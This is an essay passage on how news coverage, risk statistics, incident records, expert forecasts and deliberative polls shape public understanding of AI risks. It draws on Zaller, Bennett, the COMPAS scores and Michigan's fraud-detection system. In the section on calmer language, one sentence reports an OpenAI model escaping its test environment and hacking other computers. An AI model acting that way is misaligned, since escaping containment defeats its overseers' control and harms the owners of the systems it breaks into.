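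On present evidence, Sunstein has the better case on robotaxi crashes, which we can count. His case is weaker when people disagree about what to count, as with AI that sentences criminals. A judge who can explain a sentence may be worth having even if software makes slightly fewer mistakes. Sunstein says that policy should "respond to people's values, not to their errors", but a poll showing fear of AI doesn't separate values from errors.

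### News as a burglar alarm

Voters may not need to understand AI very well to oversee it. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, argues that popular news should work like a burglar alarm, staying quiet about most things and alerting people when something needs urgent attention. He thinks critics of journalism expect too much of citizens when they want the news to give everyone enough information to form an opinion on every major issue, which he calls the "Full News" standard. Most people have neither the time nor the wish to follow that much news.

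Zaller borrows his picture of the citizen from the historian Michael Schudson, who compares citizens to parents at a swimming pool who aren't studying their children but will jump up if one gets into trouble. This works in politics only if someone else does the watching. Zaller relies on parties and interest groups, which scrutinise politicians for their own reasons and tell voters when they find a problem.

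Coverage of the U.S. Congress came fairly close to this standard. Douglas Arnold studied 25 local newspapers and the representatives they covered, 22 of whom were seeking re-election. The newspapers ran an average of 81 articles on each of the five close races and about 18 on each of the other 17, so voters heard most about the races where their votes could matter. The standard is undemanding, but the *Chicago Sun-Times* still failed it, publishing only 16 articles about a close race.

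Under this standard, most people wouldn't need to know how language models work, as long as they heard when a company had hidden a dangerous test result. Such problems are harder to uncover than a representative's votes, which an opposition party can look up, because AI companies keep most test results, complaints and near misses to themselves. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies journalism and computing, uses the term "algorithmic accountability reporting" for investigations of software that makes decisions about people. Such reporting is one of the main outside checks on these systems, along with lawsuits and independent research.

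Warnings about AI have so far depended on a few people willing to speak or sue. Jacob Coxon resigned before accusing his former employers of recklessness, Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, and a local news site identified the company behind Tucson's data centre. Employees who speak up may lose well-paid jobs, so a serious problem can go unreported if everyone who knows about it has something to lose.

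The AI risks people hear about also depend on the outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, co-authored by Diakopoulos, found that news media in six countries prioritised different AI risks, and that left- and right-leaning American outlets described them in politicised language. The paper suggests that officials could still use news as a supplementary source, because technical assessments of an AI system often overlook its effects on society.

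Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, replies that the news already works like a burglar alarm, but a bad one that goes off constantly over scandals and minor threats. Many people who have given up on news blame its negative and alarming content. According to Bennett, American television showed more and more violent crime in the early 1990s while murder rates were falling. Politicians saw that the issue would win votes and passed "three strikes" laws, which gave very long sentences to repeat offenders, some of them for fairly minor crimes. Bennett says these policies had little demonstrable effect on later crime rates.

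This crime wave fits the full argument about negative news more closely than any of the AI cases, because misleading coverage seems to have worried the public and led to harmful laws. But politicians who campaigned on crime also gave reporters something to cover, so the news was probably not the only cause.

Bennett also objects that Zaller has no answer when an alarm fails to ring. Journalists tend to report a problem once officials argue about it in public, so they can miss one that both sides prefer to leave alone. In October 2013 Michigan began using an automated system to detect unemployment fraud. It was simpler than today's AI, but it could accuse people without a human checking the case. The state later reviewed 22,427 accusations the computer had made by itself and found 93% were wrong. The system had run for almost two years. People who were wrongly accused could see the mistake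 in their own case, but only the agency had the records that would show a pattern.

Zaller concedes that noisy coverage may "dupe the public or stir injurious passion", but says this can happen under any standard and that the answer is to teach reporters to be responsible. Bennett thinks the older ideal of full, serious news keeps false alarms down. Bennett's position fits AI better, because somebody has to read the court papers and request the records before anyone can tell whether an alarm is false. A newsroom that waits for a dramatic event will also find fewer cases like Michigan's.

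### The costs of false alarms and misses

An editor who hears that an AI system may be dangerous can make two mistakes. A loud story about a system that works well wastes effort and may put people off something useful. Silence about a faulty one lets the harm continue, and some harms are irreversible. How sure the editor should be before publishing depends on the cost of each mistake. These are invented costs, in millions of dollars:

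| Possible fault | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed fault | Publish if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot quotes wrong prices | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Hospital software misses tumours | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A control system could black out a region | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |

The cost of a missed fault includes only the harm that a story would have prevented. The last column comes from a simple formula:

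threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fault).

For the hospital, publishing has the lower expected cost when the chance of a fault is above 20%, which is 20 ÷ (20 + 80). If the editor thinks there is a 25% chance that the software is faulty, the expected cost is $15 million (0.75 × 20) for publishing and $20 million (0.25 × 80) for staying silent, so the story should run. A false alarm is expensive because the hospital might switch off software that was finding tumours.

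The low threshold for the blackout would allow many false alarms. If an editor published 100 such stories, each with a 1% chance of being right, we would expect 99 false alarms. They would cost $4,950 million, exactly what the one correct story would save. Long before the hundredth story, many readers would have stopped paying attention, as Bennett warns, and correct warnings would become less useful. If a correct warning then prevented only half the damage, the threshold would rise to 50 ÷ (50 + 2,475), or about 2%.

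Editors often have options between a prominent story and no story. They can publish a short report and state how uncertain the evidence is, or they can spend another week checking. For the chatbot, waiting a week means another week of wrong prices. For the control system, the blackout might happen during that week, so irreversible harm is a reason to publish earlier as well as on weaker evidence.

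The people who decide whether to publish suffer little from either a false alarm or a missed one. False alarms hurt companies most directly, and missed ones hurt the public. Slovic uses the 1982 Tylenol poisonings to show how much alarm can cost a company. After someone killed seven people by putting cyanide in Tylenol capsules, the print media ran more than 125,000 stories, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, lost over a billion dollars, although it had not caused the deaths. A newspaper may gain readers from a frightening story whether or not the story is right, so we can't expect newsrooms to settle on the best threshold for publishing by themselves.

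The table also doesn't settle the dispute between Sunstein and his critics, because someone has to decide what counts as a harm. If people have a right not to be test subjects, the harm from a missed fault includes more than medical bills. With a fixed amount of evidence, an editor who lowers the threshold will miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. An editor can reduce both only by getting better information.

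### Rates and incident records

A simple improvement would be for reporters to put a rate next to each striking case. A report of a robotaxi crash could say how many miles the cars had driven that year and how often human drivers crash over the same distance. But as the coal mines show, a reporter has to decide what to divide by, and that choice can change the conclusion.

A well-known investigation of software in criminal courts shows how much the choice can matter. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Courts used the scores to judge how likely defendants were to commit another crime. ProPublica checked who had done so within two years:

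| Question | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, how many had a higher-risk label? | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a higher-risk label, how many did reoffend? | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first row that the program was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a label meant about the same for both groups, as the second row suggests. Both rows come from the same records. When one group reoffends more often than another, an imperfect score generally cannot make all such error rates equal. A court has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and a defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about the first row. A reporter who printed only the second row would have been accurate but would have played down a justified complaint.

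It is also unclear how much rates affect readers. Slovic says that when experts recite risk statistics, people often don't change their attitudes, because they define risk more broadly than the experts do. A small percentage can also represent many people when a product has a large number of users. OpenAI could describe conversations with signs of suicidal planning as involving 0.15% of its weekly users or 1.2 million people, so a story should give both figures.

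Better rates require better records of what goes wrong. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and researchers can search it for similar failures. Stanford's yearly AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database in 2024, 56% more than the year before. If AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen by 22% (1.56 ÷ 2 = 0.78). The database relies heavily on news reports, so the count could also have risen because more journalists were writing about AI. This reliance also gives the database many of the same gaps as the news, so a lack of entries does not prove that a company's product is safe.

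Aviation has a better system for reporting mistakes and near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Newspapers would rarely hear about a near miss on their own. California has taken a step in this direction for AI by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law exempts individual reports from public records requests, and the state will publish anonymous summaries starting in 2027. This may encourage honest reporting, but journalists will not be able to tell from a summary which company had the problem.

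### Constructive journalism and calmer language

Constructive journalism tries to add context, possible solutions and public discussion to the usual reports of what went wrong. Vestergaard and colleagues, who did their Danish study at an institute devoted to this approach, recommend that reporters quote more kinds of people, check whether AI delivers what companies promised, and cover firms that have decided against it. These changes would make Danish coverage less enthusiastic about AI. The researchers found few articles about limited or absent use, though Eurostat figures show that only 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025.

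The evidence that reporting on solutions helps readers is mixed. In *Solutions Journalism* (2019), Karen McIntyre reported an experiment in which people who read about an effective solution to a social problem felt less bad and liked the article more than those who read only about the problem, but were no more willing to act. Slovic found that bad news destroys trust more easily than good news builds it. He asked people about 45 imagined events at nuclear power plants, and a year without safety problems did little to increase their trust. A newspaper should therefore not expect hopeful stories about AI to restore the trust lost after a disaster.

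An editor could also misuse the approach to soften a story that should alarm people. If a company's software has wrongly accused thousands of benefit claimants, naming the official who ignored the complaints may be more useful than describing the software's promising new version.

Calmer definitions of AI carry the same risk. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to call AI a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to say it is not aware or conscious. In focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this and began to talk about how humans could control it. The institute wanted them to think more about biased data and less about what it considers a misconception.

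But a system does not have to be conscious to be dangerous. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other computers did not need feelings to do it, and a faulty program can shut down a power grid without being aware of anything. People who stop worrying because AI isn't conscious do so for a poor reason, even if their worry was exaggerated. The institute itself warns of a different side effect, that people may conclude a mere data process must be objective.

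### Forecasts beside polls

Newspapers could print expert forecasts next to opinion polls. A report that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival would be more informative if it also included the probabilities that experts and good forecasters give to a major disaster, and how much they disagree.

Some evidence suggests that expert information can change views of AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human or an algorithmic manager. Working for the algorithm affected participants' job satisfaction and performance, but not their views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare. Expert commentary did change those views, and the effect was still present days later. Sceptics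 who read that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent became more supportive, while people who read about risks such as racial bias became less supportive.

The experiment shows that expert information can persuade people, but not that it makes their beliefs more accurate, because participants' views moved in whichever direction the commentary pointed. The result is still encouraging for anyone who thinks facts can influence the debate, particularly as Margalit found that opinions had not yet become fixed along party lines.

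Forecasts can also give false comfort. A reader who relied on the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate that an AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal would have worried too little about fast progress. Newspapers should therefore print forecasters' past results alongside their predictions, and say who employs the experts.

### Asking people after they have learned more

An ordinary poll records what people think when first asked. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers question a representative sample and then bring the participants together. The participants read arguments for and against several policies, discuss them in small groups and question experts, then answer the original questions again. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organisers say this produces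 more considered answers because people have to weigh the trade-offs.

Opinions can change a great deal. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls on how to meet future demand. The average share of participants willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies and the state's regulators used the results in their planning, and Texas later became the leading American state for wind power.

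Sunstein suspects that public participation in technical decisions will mostly increase fear. The forums on AI so far offer little support for this. In two of them, 1,500 people from six countries discussed chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users). Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that participants were open to a range of uses as long as companies properly informed people about them. That condition concerns consent, one of the values that Slovic says death counts leave out.

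Two citizens' juries in England showed even more clearly how people distinguish between uses. In 2019, small groups in Coventry and Manchester spent five days hearing evidence about AI that makes accurate decisions but can't explain them. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021) that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought an explanation was at least as important. Sunstein would include people's values in policy if those values survive reflection, and the jurors still cared about explanations after five days of evidence.

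At the October 2025 event in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a national group of 202 people and a Colorado group of 52 discussed proposals from Colorado's consumer AI act. The act covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. The organisers compared participants with control groups to separate the effect of the discussion from that of events in the news. Because the Colorado group was so small, its percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the state's legislators could learn which side a large majority favoured but not much about closely divided questions.

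Such events also inform only the people who attend. If 202 participants come to understand a law, that doesn't change the opinions of some 260 million other American adults, whose votes decide elections. A legislator who follows the participants may make a better decision but lose the next election. Newspapers could help by reporting which arguments changed participants' minds.

A forum's organisers choose the briefing material and the questions. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal have taken part in a Stanford forum on AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press. Companies know which design choices are open, so their involvement can make the advice more practical. But if they ask only how an agent should behave, they will not learn whether people want it at all, and they may still present the answers as public approval. Many residents at Tucson's meetings objected to the data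 centre itself, and a forum on the best way to cool it would have left out that objection.
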